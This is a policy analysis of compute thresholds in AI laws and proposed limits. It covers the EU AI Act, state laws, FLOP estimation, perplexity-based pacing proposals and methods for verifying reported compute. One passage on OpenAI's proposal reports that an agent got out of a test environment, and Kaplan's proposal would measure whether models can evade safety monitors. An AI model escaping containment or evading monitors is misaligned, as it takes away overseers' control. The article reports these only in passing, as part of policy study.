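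| US Executive Order 14110, 2023–2025 | 10^26 | Not spelled out | Report training plans, security measures and safety tests to the federal government | Secretary of Commerce |

Five of the six rules use 10^26, ten times the EU's figure. In Executive Order 14110, this number was a stopgap meant to apply until the Secretary of Commerce set more detailed conditions. It is still in use, although the order is no longer in force. Illinois's threshold mirrors the one in the order, according to *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, a summary by the law firm McDermott.

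The order also covered computing clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations a second. Ansari credits the order with showing that a government can run a reporting system based on compute, but adds that nobody tested how accurate the reports would be if developers wanted to mislead. A newer federal order sets up a voluntary scheme for frontier models. That order specifies no amount of compute and leaves that decision to the director of the National Security Agency, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*.

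### The EU AI Act

The AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act classes such a model as having systemic risk. Its developer must evaluate it, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission, which alone enforces these duties, interprets them. Only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation. The Commission expects developers to proceed as follows:

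1. Before the main training run starts, the developer estimates the total compute the model will need.
2. If the estimate is above 10^25 FLOP, the developer notifies the Commission within two weeks. It gives the figure to two significant digits, such as 2.3 × 10^25, and describes how it arrived at it.
3. If the estimate is lower, the developer keeps track of compute during training and after release, and notifies the Commission if the total passes the threshold or is going to.

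Developers can realistically estimate a model's training compute in advance because large training runs require long planning and developers have to reserve the chips. Any further training by the same developer adds to the model's total, so a model can cross the threshold after its release.

The compute figure alone doesn't settle a model's classification. A developer above the threshold can argue that its model lacks high-impact capabilities, using actual or forecast test results. It has to prove its case, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. The Commission won't accept the argument that safeguards have already dealt with the risks. It can also apply the classification to a model below 10^25 FLOP if it judges the model's capabilities or impact to be equivalent, so training a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP doesn't guarantee that a developer avoids the duties.

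The Commission also says that "high-impact capabilities" doesn't refer to a fixed level, because the most advanced models keep improving. The legal test therefore becomes harder to meet over time, but the threshold for presuming that a model meets it stays at 10^25 FLOP. As training runs grow, more models will exceed the threshold without being among the most advanced, and more developers will have grounds to contest the presumption.

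The Commission can fine a developer that fails to notify it when required up to 3% of the company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026.

### California, New York and Illinois

California's law, SB 53, applies to a "frontier model" trained with more than 10^26 operations. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a copy from an online archive of AI laws, the total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. (Fine-tuning is further training on a narrower set of data. In reinforcement learning, the model improves by trying out answers and receiving a score for them.)

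Anyone who has trained such a model, or started to, is a frontier developer. A frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases the model. The law lists seven items that every report must include, among them the release date, supported languages and intended uses, but training compute isn't on the list.

In the EU, the Commission can question the compute figure. In California, the developer calculates the figure privately and then either publishes a report or doesn't. If it wrongly concludes that a model is below 10^26, the reporting rules give the state no figure to check. The Commission can also designate a model that is below the threshold, but California's law, SB 53, includes no equivalent power. The legislature acknowledged this gap in the law's opening findings, saying that models from smaller companies or from behind the frontier may pose catastrophic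 risks in the future and might then require another law.

The heaviest duties also depend on annual revenue. Only developers with more than $500 million, including affiliates' revenue, must publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also send the state summaries of the risks from using their frontier models internally, normally every three months. Revenue is harder to misjudge than training compute, and a company can't change it by changing how it trains a model. A company with one model above 10^26 operations is already a frontier developer, so keeping a second model below the threshold would spare it only the duties for that second model.

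Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a law firm's summary, says the Illinois statute closely follows the definitions and thresholds of SB 53 and New York's amended RAISE Act. The governor of Illinois signed the statute on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* calls it the first US law to require annual independent audits of large developers.

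These state laws cover any developer whose models are available to users in the state, wherever the developer is based. So far they affect few models. Crowell & Moring report that only a handful exceed 10^26 operations today, but analysts project about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030.

### Two ways to estimate training compute

No instrument reads off a model's training compute, so the developer has to calculate it. The European Commission accepts any method and describes two that are in wide use. The first starts from the hardware:

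training compute = chips × seconds of use × peak operations per second × utilization

Utilization is the fraction of the chips' peak speed that the training run actually achieves. Chips lose time when they wait for data or for one another. Suppose a developer uses 20,000 chips for 90 days, or 7.776 million seconds. Each chip can perform 10^15 operations a second, and utilization is 40%:

20,000 × 7,776,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 6.2 × 10^25 FLOP

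The second method starts from the model and its data:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

A token is a word or part of a word. For each token, the model performs about two operations per parameter to produce a prediction, a multiplication and an addition. It takes about four more per parameter to work out how the parameters should change, which makes six. If the model in the example has 400 billion parameters and its developer trains it on 26 trillion tokens, the result is almost the same:

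6 × (4 × 10^11) × (2.6 × 10^13) = 6.2 × 10^25 FLOP

This formula is an approximation for large "dense" language models, which use every parameter to process every token. For a model that uses only some of its parameters at a time, the formula would give too high a figure unless the developer counted only the active parameters.

The hardware method is only as accurate as its utilization figure. If the true utilization in the example were 30% instead of 40%, the total would fall by a quarter, to 4.7 × 10^25 FLOP, even though the chips, dates and electricity bill would be the same. Engineers often calculate utilization by dividing the number of operations the model needed, taken from the second method, by the number the chips could have done at full speed. A hardware estimate that uses such a figure will automatically agree with the second method, so it isn't an independent check.

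The Commission had to assume a utilization rate in one of its own examples. It estimated an image model's training compute from a published total of 200,000 chip-hours, assuming a peak speed of 3 × 10^14 operations a second and 50% utilization. The result was about 10^23 FLOP, which is also the Commission's rough threshold for counting a model as general-purpose. At 30% utilization, the estimate would be 6.5 × 10^22 FLOP, clearly below that threshold.

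An estimate sent to the Commission may be off by up to 30%, provided it reflects the developer's best judgment. The developer must also document its assumptions and the uncertainty. If a developer reports 6.2 × 10^25 FLOP, the true figure could therefore be anywhere from 4.3 × 10^25 to 8.1 × 10^25. That whole range is above the EU's threshold and below the American ones, so the error would not change this developer's duties.

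A 30% error could matter for a model close to a threshold. A developer could honestly estimate 8 × 10^24 FLOP for a model that really took 1.04 × 10^25, and so not notify the Commission. But 30% is a small error for the system as a whole, because frontier training compute has recently grown fivefold a year, and at that rate it rises by 30% in two months.

### What the total leaves out

A larger uncertainty is which operations belong in the total. The Commission wants developers to include all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, with some exceptions.

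| Use of compute | Included in the EU total? |
|---|---|
| The main training run, fine-tuning and anything else that directly updates the parameters | Yes |
| Generating private synthetic data (training data that a model produces) | Yes |
| Training earlier models whose parameters go into the new one | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Training a larger model that the new one learns to imitate | No |
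| Training reward models, which score answers during reinforcement learning | No |
| Research that helps only through what people learn from it, including failed experiments with synthetic data | No |
| Evaluations and safety tests | No |
| Repeating calculations to save memory | No |

Some of these exceptions are large. For instance, when a developer repeats calculations to save memory, the chips may perform up to a third more operations than the factor-of-six formula gives. A developer using the hardware method would have to subtract the extra operations.

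Unlike withholding a block in Bitcoin, doing useless computation can't lower a developer's total. The Commission requires developers to count the compute used to generate private synthetic data even if they discard the data, so a developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten must count the compute for all 100. Grunspan and Pérez-Marco's correction to Bitcoin's difficulty formula also counts discarded blocks.

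The AI count is weak because it leaves out some useful computing. In October 2025, writers from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind argued that such computing was making the total a steadily worse guide to what models can do. When EU lawmakers drafted the AI Act, 90–99% of training compute went to pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Developers now rely much more on other methods.

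In distillation, a small "student" model learns to imitate a larger "teacher". DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities and needed only 3% of the compute used to train the teacher. The EU's rules don't count the teacher's training compute toward the student's total. Generating synthetic data can also take a lot of compute. For Microsoft's phi-4 model, reportedly an extreme case, it took about a quarter of the pre-training budget. The EU's AI Act counts this compute if the data stay private, but Executive Order 14110 did not count it. California's definition doesn't mention synthetic data, teacher models or reward models.

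Some operations also improve a model more than others, and a compute total doesn't show the difference. The writers compare two OpenAI models from 2024, GPT-4o and o1, which they believe started from the same base. o1 had extra training in step-by-step reasoning and more time to think before answering. It scored 77% on a test of graduate-level science questions, compared with 48% for GPT-4o. The extra training probably took less than 10% of the compute used in pre-training, and the writers estimate that spending the same compute on more pre-training would have made almost no difference. OpenAI has not published the compute figures, so the comparison depends on the writers' best guesses, but a small error in compute could not explain such a large gap in scores.

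Finally, a model can do more when it has tools such as web search or a place to run code, and training compute doesn't measure that gain. Like Heim and Koessler, the writers still see compute as a way for governments to choose which models to look at more closely. Auditors can examine it after training, and the most capable models will probably still be among those trained with the most compute.

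### Whether thresholds invite gaming

Cohere, which develops language models, warned in 2024 that compute thresholds invite gaming. CERRE (2025), a European think tank on regulation, objects more broadly that the AI Act's reliance on a single number departs from the principle that laws should not favor one technology over another.

Heim and Koessler reply to the first concern that training with less compute gives a weaker and probably safer model. This answers the concern only if the developer changes nothing else. The comparison between GPT-4o and o1 suggests that a change in training methods can make a large difference, so a developer could end up with a more capable model while using less total compute.

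But developers have strong reasons to adopt better methods whether or not there is a threshold. Distillation is popular because small models are faster and cheaper to run, as Epoch AI explains. If an efficient new model stays under 10^26 operations, the law will not cover it, even if its developer never tried to avoid the threshold. This is a more serious problem for the thresholds than deliberate avoidance, because it grows with ordinary technical progress.

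Epoch AI's examples show that the count can miss important compute, but none involves a developer that chose a model's size to stay below a legal threshold. Public evidence of such a choice would be hard to find, because the EU's duty to notify begins only at the threshold and SB 53 doesn't require developers to publish training compute. Even if a model were known to be just under a threshold, the reason might be the developer's budget, a shortage of chips or a decision to build something cheap to run. Internal documents or testimony could reveal the reason, as they could for a Bitcoin miner that switched off at a time that benefited it.

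Misreporting is a more basic problem because it requires no clever choice of method. Ansari notes that regulators also have no independent technical way to confirm that a developer has disclosed every relevant training run. But a false report carries legal risk, and the developer's own records and staff could expose it.

The largest developers have the least incentive to stay below a threshold. Grok 4's estimated training compute is five times the American threshold of 10^26, the higher of the two, and a company competing at that level would have to give up most of its compute to get below either one. Developers just behind the frontier have more incentive, and many of them will soon be near 10^26.

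### Changing the thresholds

None of these laws resets its threshold by a formula. Under the AI Act, the Commission can change the figure through a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object. The Act lists better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons for a change but doesn't specify how much weight to give either.

The decision has been slow and political. In July 2025, Bertuzzi (2025), a journalist at the news service MLex, reported that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, also supported a revision. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) listed a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in *AI model providers' outdated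 regulatory threshold a looming test* that the Commission had still not committed to an update, although tens of models were likely to pass 10^25 FLOP in the coming months. Bitcoin's software reset mining difficulty about 18 times between Bertuzzi's two reports.

Ansari cites a proposal by Erben and colleagues to raise the EU's threshold to 10^26 FLOP and review it periodically. The EU amended the AI Act in 2026, but mainly to postpone its rules for high-risk uses of AI. The National Law Review notes that the duties for general-purpose models stayed on their original timetable.

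By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the state's definition of a frontier model so that it covers models at the frontier. According to the text published by AGORA, the department must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will apply to them, how simple the definition is, and whether outsiders can verify it. The legislature would have to pass any change. South Korea's law leaves the number to a presidential decree, so the government can change it without new legislation.

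One EU threshold does depend on another developer's figure. The Commission treats a company that modifies somebody else's general-purpose model as the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than a third of the original's training compute. Mishcon de Reya's *GPAI model guidance and training data templates published by Commission* describes this as an indicative criterion. For an original that took 6 × 10^25 FLOP, the threshold is 2 × 10^25 FLOP. If the original developer reported too low a figure, the threshold for companies modifying its model would also be too low, and more of them would have a provider's duties. Unlike a miner who gets a lower difficulty, the original developer wouldn't get an easier threshold for its own next model.

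A low compute figure could affect the main thresholds only by influencing the officials who review them, and that influence would probably not lighten developers' duties. Regulators who underestimate the largest training runs have less reason to raise a threshold, so it would stay low and continue to cover smaller models.

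## Thresholds and limits that move with the frontier

The AI thresholds now in force stay fixed until an authority changes them, so a developer can't move one by using more or less compute. Some proposals would give up that stability so that thresholds keep pace with the technology. The simplest would tie the threshold to the largest training run so far, which makes it the closest AI counterpart to Bitcoin's difficulty adjustment.

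### Frontier-connected thresholds

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, describe how such a threshold could work. A regulator finds the model with the most training compute to date. For the next three months, extra duties apply to any new model trained with at least a tenth as much, including one that sets a new record. In one line:

threshold for the next three months = largest training run so far ÷ 10

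They call this a frontier-connected threshold and refer to an earlier discussion by Anderljung and colleagues in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023).

If the largest run used 5 × 10^26 FLOP, Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, the threshold would be 5 × 10^25, five times the EU's figure and half the American one. If the largest run grew fivefold over the next year, the threshold would rise to 2.5 × 10^26. The developer of a new model trained with 10^26 FLOP would therefore have extra duties in the first year but not in the second.

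The attraction for regulators is a steady workload. Kumar and Manning forecast how many models each kind of threshold would cover, in four steps:

1. They project the total compute used for AI, which grows about 4.1-fold a year in their median case. This is a weighted average of two estimates, 3.4 and 6.3, with three times as much weight on the lower one.
2. They assign 40% of the total to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. The rest goes to running models, experiments and other uses.
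3. They divide the training compute among models of different sizes, following the pattern of 296 models from 2017 to 2023. In 2023, models within a factor of ten of the largest used 90% of it.
4. They draw models at random from each size class until its compute runs out, and repeat the whole simulation 1,000 times.

The table gives their median forecasts. The two rows that count new models above a fixed threshold come from subtracting each year's total from the next year's.

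| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All models so far above 10^25 FLOP | 45 | 77 | 117 | 165 |
| All models so far above 10^26 FLOP | 7 | 24 | 47 | 81 |
| New models that year above 10^25 FLOP | 22 | 32 | 40 | 48 |
| New models that year above 10^26 FLOP | 7 | 17 | 23 | 34 |
| New models that year within a factor of ten of the largest | 14 | 15 | 16 | 15 |

The best-known figures, 165 and 81 models by the end of 2028, are running totals, while the 14 to 16 models covered by the moving threshold are new models each year. The yearly gap is smaller but still large. In 2028, about 48 new models would pass the EU's threshold, while the moving threshold would cover 15. These projections are very uncertain, with 90% ranges for 2028 of 103 to 306 models in total above 10^25 FLOP and 7 to 35 new models covered by the moving threshold.

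The steady count follows largely from the assumptions. In a typical simulation, the largest run uses about 16% of the year's training compute. If all the models within a factor of ten of the largest use 90%, together they use about 5.6 times as much as the largest run. If they average two fifths of the largest run each, there are about 14 of them. The year's total compute cancels out, so its growth doesn't affect the count.

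Bitcoin's difficulty adjustment also holds a number steady, the pace of new blocks, by measuring that pace and adjusting the difficulty to correct it. A frontier-connected threshold has no such correction, so it would cover more models if many more developers began training models close to the largest size.

Past counts were less steady than the forecast. From 2020 to 2023, the yearly number of new models within a factor of ten of the largest was 7, 19, 16 and 11. Kumar and Manning consider these counts strong support for the forecast, because all four fall within the 90% ranges their method gives for those years. But the test is fairly easy to pass, since the method uses data from the same years.

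In April 2025, about 30 public models exceeded 10^25 FLOP and two exceeded 10^26, according to the estimates the paper cites. The forecast for the end of 2026, with a 90% range of 12 to 38 models above 10^26 FLOP, looks too high. No comparable public count exists for late 2026, but the law firm Crowell & Moring put the number at only a handful this year. Either figure could be wrong, since many developers keep their training compute secret.

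### Who gains when the threshold moves

Kumar and Manning don't consider whether developers might report strategically. They mention only that regulation could make companies less willing to release models above a threshold, which would leave fewer models to count. The following analysis is therefore inferred from the rule itself, which no law in force uses.

Every miner affects Bitcoin's difficulty adjustment in proportion to its hash power, whereas a frontier-connected threshold depends only on the largest training run. If a regulator underestimates or misses that run, the second-largest run limits how far the threshold can fall. For example, suppose the threshold is one-tenth of the largest run, and the two largest runs took 5 × 10^26 and 4 × 10^26 FLOP. Missing the largest run entirely would lower the threshold only from 5 × 10^25 to 4 × 10^25 FLOP.

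A figure that is too high has no such limit. Bitcoin's software measures each epoch afresh, so a misleading reading affects only one reset. The size of the largest run so far can only go up, so if a regulator accepted an exaggerated figure, the threshold would stay too high until somebody found the mistake or a real run overtook it.

The benefits of manipulating the adjustment also differ from Bitcoin's. When Bitcoin's difficulty falls, every miner earns more per machine, including the one who wasted work to bring it down. Keeping a frontier-connected threshold low lightens nobody's duties and leaves more models covered. Developers some way behind the frontier gain when the threshold rises, because their next models may no longer be covered. The developer with the largest run has the same duties either way. It might want its smaller rivals to have more paperwork, but holding back its own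 largest run to keep the threshold low would leave it with a weaker model.

As under a fixed threshold, useless computing can't lower the measured compute, so it can only raise the maximum or leave it unchanged. A developer that raised the maximum would have paid for the world's largest training run and would have extra duties for the resulting model.

### When the most capable models don't use the most compute

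The more serious weakness of a threshold tied to the frontier is that the largest training run may be a poor guide to the most capable models. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier of AI capabilities, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026). *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) adds that the figures include reinforcement learning and other later training, and quotes Anthropic's statement that many of the models used considerably less.

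Suppose a developer trains one of the world's most capable models with 4 × 10^25 FLOP. The EU's fixed threshold would cover it, but a frontier-connected threshold of 5 × 10^25 would not. Training methods also improve, so a developer could match that model a year later with less compute, while the largest training run elsewhere would probably have raised the frontier-connected threshold. That threshold would then exempt models as capable as ones it had covered before.

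Kumar and Manning write that the case for a moving threshold depends partly on whether a model's risk comes from the absolute amount of compute used to train it or from its position relative to the frontier. A relative rule makes sense if regulators mainly want to watch the newest and least understood models. It makes less sense for a specific danger, such as help with making a weapon, because that danger doesn't shrink when somebody else trains a larger model.

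Anthropic wants a lower threshold. It called 10^26 FLOP a starting point when it supported California's SB 53, and since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25 for large developers. McCandlish argued that 10^26 alone could miss capable models, and that regulators should also consider what a model can do and how fast AI is speeding up AI research. According to IT之家, McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most developers, because the company believes it trains models more efficiently. If so, the recommendation goes against Anthropic's narrow interest in avoiding duties.

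### OpenAI's proposed limits

Other proposals do not rely on counting compute. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (22 November 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, proposed that developers compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), by chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman, calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

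Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, summarizes the two principles in the November 30 proposal. The limits can loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and developers should have to show that their safeguards are adequate before they pass each limit. In September, after one of its agents got out of a test environment, OpenAI temporarily stopped training and testing its strongest models, which the company says put it at a competitive disadvantage. It wants shared rules so that cautious companies don't fall behind. The proposal doesn't specify the first limit, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

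Perplexity measures prediction, not compute. A language model reads a text one token at a time and gives a probability to each possible next token. Developers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, which is also called loss:

log-perplexity = average of −ln(probability given to the token that actually came next)

A model that always gives the correct token a probability of one half has a log-perplexity of 0.69. Lower scores are better, and a perfect predictor would score zero. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities to appear at around 0.68 to 0.70, according to a passage quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026). Under the proposal, developers would agree not to cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a specific milestone, such as a successor to today's method of reading the reasoning that a model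 writes out.

If a better training method produces a better predictor with the same compute, perplexity falls but the count of operations stays the same. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), a post for the AI evaluation group METR, examines OpenAI's scores for 13 models. The scores fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and have fallen by about 0.156 a year since then, roughly seven times as fast. A METR employee quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) considers perplexity a better basis for limits than compute alone, because more efficient use of compute appears to be a large part of recent progress.

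But the scores also depend on the test text and on how a model divides it into tokens. OpenAI uses text from its own codebase, which other companies don't have. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models use more tokens per word. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, and the logarithms for the whole passage add up to 90. The model that splits it into 100 tokens scores 0.90, while the one that splits it into 130 scores 0.69 and appears to have reached Pachocki's range, although it predicts no better. Dividing by the number of characters would remove this difference, but the companies would still need to use the same text.

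### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic's chief science officer responded on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), publishing the company's own loss figures and offering to work on shared measures. Kaplan values loss as a research tool but argues that a limit based on it would miss much of what makes a model capable. Loss covers only pre-training, so it doesn't reflect the reinforcement learning that comes afterward.

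The clearest evidence is a comparison of OpenAI's own models, reported in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026). Its capability scores come from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests.

| Model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
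| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

The first three models have almost the same loss, yet their scores differ by 22 points. A loss limit between 0.88 and 0.90 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet also have nearly identical losses but score 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan concludes that loss indicates a model's minimum capability but not its maximum.

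Companies might also respond to a limit in ways that weaken it. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) reports Anthropic's concern that companies would rely more on reinforcement learning, which has safety problems of its own, and would use the waiting time to find better training methods. Once the limit loosened, they could apply, all at once, everything they had learned.

OpenAI's proposal accounts for part of this criticism. According to *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026), Pachocki wants limits based on perplexity "and other measurements" and acknowledged that perplexity misses advances outside pre-training. Larsen and colleagues add that a company could game the measure. Auditors could have trouble identifying this, they argue, because some ordinary changes in training could worsen a score and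 experts might disagree about which changes count as gaming. They would still welcome the limit if a reasonable third party administered it, because they think outsiders would probably notice flagrant gaming and could then improve the standard.

Kaplan prefers a combination of three measures: how capable a model is after all its training, whether it can evade safety monitors, and how much AI is accelerating AI research. Outside auditors working inside the companies would check the figures. The combination would be harder to satisfy with a misleading result on one test, but would require more judgment than a single number.

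Perplexity resembles Bitcoin's reading more than a compute count does, because perplexity and Bitcoin's reading can both miss a great deal of computing. Bitcoin's software counts blocks and no other hashing, and a perplexity score doesn't count reinforcement learning, however much compute it uses. Unlike a misleading reading in Bitcoin, a misleading perplexity score wouldn't loosen the next limit. Loosening it would depend on progress in monitoring and safeguards, and people would have to judge whether that progress was sufficient.

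### Limits on compute by purpose

Another proposal would keep compute as the measure but count it by purpose. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) propose using legislation or voluntary commitments to limit how much compute companies use to make AI more capable. Companies could use their remaining compute for other work, such as safety research and serving customers.

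Such a limit gives companies a reason to relabel their work. Westover and Sheffield want a definition that still slows AI progress when companies change or relabel what they do. In doubtful cases, they would rather count harmless work as capabilities research than let real capabilities research go uncounted. The simplest definition would cover everything an AI company does, leaving nothing to relabel, but they reject it because it would also restrict safety research. The European Commission faced a similar choice when it excluded safety tests and failed experiments from its count of training compute.

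### Caps in proposed treaties

Proposals for international treaties go further and would ban training runs above caps that range from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. A draft agreement that researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published in 2025 sets a cap of 10^24, a tenth of the EU's threshold. Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025) proposes 10^27, about twice the estimated compute of Grok 4.

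These caps are fixed numbers, and the treaty's institutions would decide whether to change them. Most of the pressure would be to lower them. If better methods let developers reach a given capability with a third of the compute, a cap of 10^24 FLOP would have to fall to about 3.3 × 10^23 FLOP to be equally strict. A threshold tied to the frontier would instead rise as training runs grew.

If everybody obeyed a cap, no run would exceed it, so the size of the largest run would be a poor measure of progress. The officials would also have to know how much capability developers could get from the permitted compute. The developers know this best and have commercial reasons to keep it secret, whether or not they want to influence the cap. McCandlish made Anthropic's disclosure because outsiders had generally overestimated the compute behind its models. Officials who shared that mistake would probably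 have been slow to lower a cap.

backslashN sees the disclosure as bad news for treaties that depend on monitoring compute. One proposal, known as Plan A, assumes that governments can safely let companies publish better training methods, because they would be monitoring every computing cluster large enough to exploit them. If frontier models need less compute than expected, smaller and unmonitored clusters might soon be enough. A commenter replied that this depends on how much compute the more dangerous capabilities require, which nobody has established publicly.

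### Carbon credits for waste gas

None of these AI proposals has been in force long enough to show how companies would respond. A case from climate policy shows that companies can respond to a badly designed measurement by producing waste. Under the Kyoto Protocol's Joint Implementation scheme, projects that cut greenhouse gas emissions could earn credits to sell. Some Russian chemical plants earned them by destroying two waste gases, HFC-23 and SF6. Destroying a small amount earned many credits because, according to Carbon Brief's *Russian industry paid to increase emissions under UN carbon credits scheme*, the gases have 12,000 and 16,300 times the warming effect of carbon dioxide over 20 years.

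*Perverse effects of carbon markets on HFC-23 and SF6 abatement projects* (Schneider and Kollmuss, 2015) reports that all the Russian projects for these gases increased their waste gas to unprecedented levels once the extra gas could earn credits, according to the abstract quoted in the Adam Smith Institute's *Why the answer is a carbon tax and not carbon credits*. Physics Today's *Loophole exploited in carbon-credit facilities* (2015) reports that at least two plants made more waste gas without a matching increase in their main products. Credits could bring in more than it cost to destroy the gas, and sometimes more than it cost to make the main product.

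The scheme measured how much gas a plant destroyed, but the climate benefited only if the plant would otherwise have released that gas. Making gas just to destroy it raised the measured amount without reducing emissions. Waste is profitable in Bitcoin for a similar reason, although there it lowers the measurement. In both cases, participants can change the figure that the rule responds to without changing what it is supposed to represent. The Russian plants had a stronger incentive than most miners because each was paid directly for its own waste, without waiting for a difficulty adjustment or sharing the gain with competitors. A compute threshold offers developers no comparable payment for useless operations.

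Schneider and Kollmuss concluded that adequate regulatory oversight is crucial. National governments regulated 97% of the projects, according to Climate Home News' *Russia, Ukraine dodgy carbon offsets cost the climate*. The timing of the increase also suggests a narrower remedy, which is to give no credit for waste gas above a plant's earlier level.

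## Ways of checking reported compute

Regulators could check the training compute that developers report against other evidence, much as Bitcoin's nodes check a block's timestamp against other clocks. The evidence ranges from a cloud company's bills to the results of rerunning part of the training. Ansari surveyed 20 mechanisms for monitoring computing, verifying claims about it or enforcing rules, and rated each as deployable now, near-term, in need of research and development, or speculative. The table uses those ratings, except for audits, which a separate study covers.

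| Check | What it observes | How it leads to a FLOP figure | Readiness | Error it could catch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud providers' records | Chips rented and hours of use | Chips × time × speed × utilization | Now | A total far too low for the chips rented |
| Power metering | Electricity use | Converts energy into hours of chip use, then as above | Now, for rough estimates | A large computing job missing from the developer's report |
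| Workload classification | Patterns in power, network and chip activity | Assigns part of a measured total to training | Now, if operators cooperate | Training recorded as another kind of work |
| Counters on the chip | Operations as the chip performs them | Adds them up | Needs research and development | A wrong utilization rate |
| Re-running parts of training | Saved parameters, data and settings | Calculates the total from the confirmed model size and data | Needs research and development | A wrong model size, amount of data or number of steps |
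| Outside audit | Records, systems and staff | Recalculates the developer's total | Basic audits now, the most thorough not yet | Operations that the developer wrongly left out |

### Cloud providers' records

Many developers rent chips from cloud companies, which already record each customer's usage for billing. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, describe two ways to turn these records into an estimate of compute. The simpler one applies the developers' own hardware formula with an assumed utilization rate, and the more precise one replaces that rate with measurements from the chips.

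In the earlier example, 20,000 chips run for 90 days, and each can perform 10^15 operations a second. At full speed they would perform 1.6 × 10^26 operations. If the developer reported only 9 × 10^24 FLOP, that would imply the chips had worked at less than 6% of capacity, and an inspector would want to know why.

There could be an innocent explanation, such as the developer training several models or using the chips mostly to serve customers. Bills don't show how the developer divided chip time among these uses, so Heim and colleagues treat the billed total as an upper limit for any single job.

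In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) think auditors could start checking cloud records within about a year. Providers would calculate each customer's operations, compare the result with billed hours, and report twice a year to the US export control agency or to accredited auditors. Avellar and Grunewald rate the method moderately effective and relatively invasive. They designed it for possible limits on the computing that foreign cloud companies may sell, but the arithmetic would be the same for a training threshold. The United States has no accreditation system for such auditors yet.

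The main weakness of providers' records is incomplete coverage. Ansari points out that each provider sees only its own customers, and that the records don't cover chips that developers own. Some leading AI companies run their own data centers. Heim and colleagues would give these companies the same duties as commercial providers. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that providers share information with one another, as banks do to detect fraud.

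### Power readings and workload classification

An electricity meter can provide a second estimate of compute. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a facility with the equivalent of 10,000 Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI chip, draws about 10 megawatts, or one kilowatt per chip. The 20,000 chips in the example would therefore use about 43 million kilowatt-hours in 90 days. An inspector could infer from this figure that the chips ran for a total of 43 million hours and, assuming 40% utilization, performed 6.2 × 10^25 FLOP.

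The result again depends on the utilization rate, and electricity use doesn't rise in proportion to the number of operations. Heim and colleagues suggest calibrating the estimate for each type of chip. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) found in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* that power readings alone put only weak limits on how much computing could have taken place, but that the limits become much tighter if an inspector can also re-run the declared work.

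A meter also can't distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation. Workload classification is meant to do this using patterns in a cluster's power use, network traffic and chip activity. Heim and colleagues report that classifiers trained on more than 3,000 jobs distinguished AI workloads with 95% accuracy across ten model designs. The researchers mostly ran the jobs themselves, on only a few kinds of hardware. Ansari therefore considers the method ready only where the operator cooperates.

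Even a classifier that is 95% accurate could produce many false alarms. Suppose a data center runs 1,000 jobs, ten of them large training runs, and the classifier mislabels 5% of the large training runs and 5% of the other jobs. It would flag nine or ten of the large training runs and about 50 other jobs, so about five out of six alarms would be false. Heim and colleagues suggest that cloud companies also ask customers what they are running, and follow up when the classification is uncertain.

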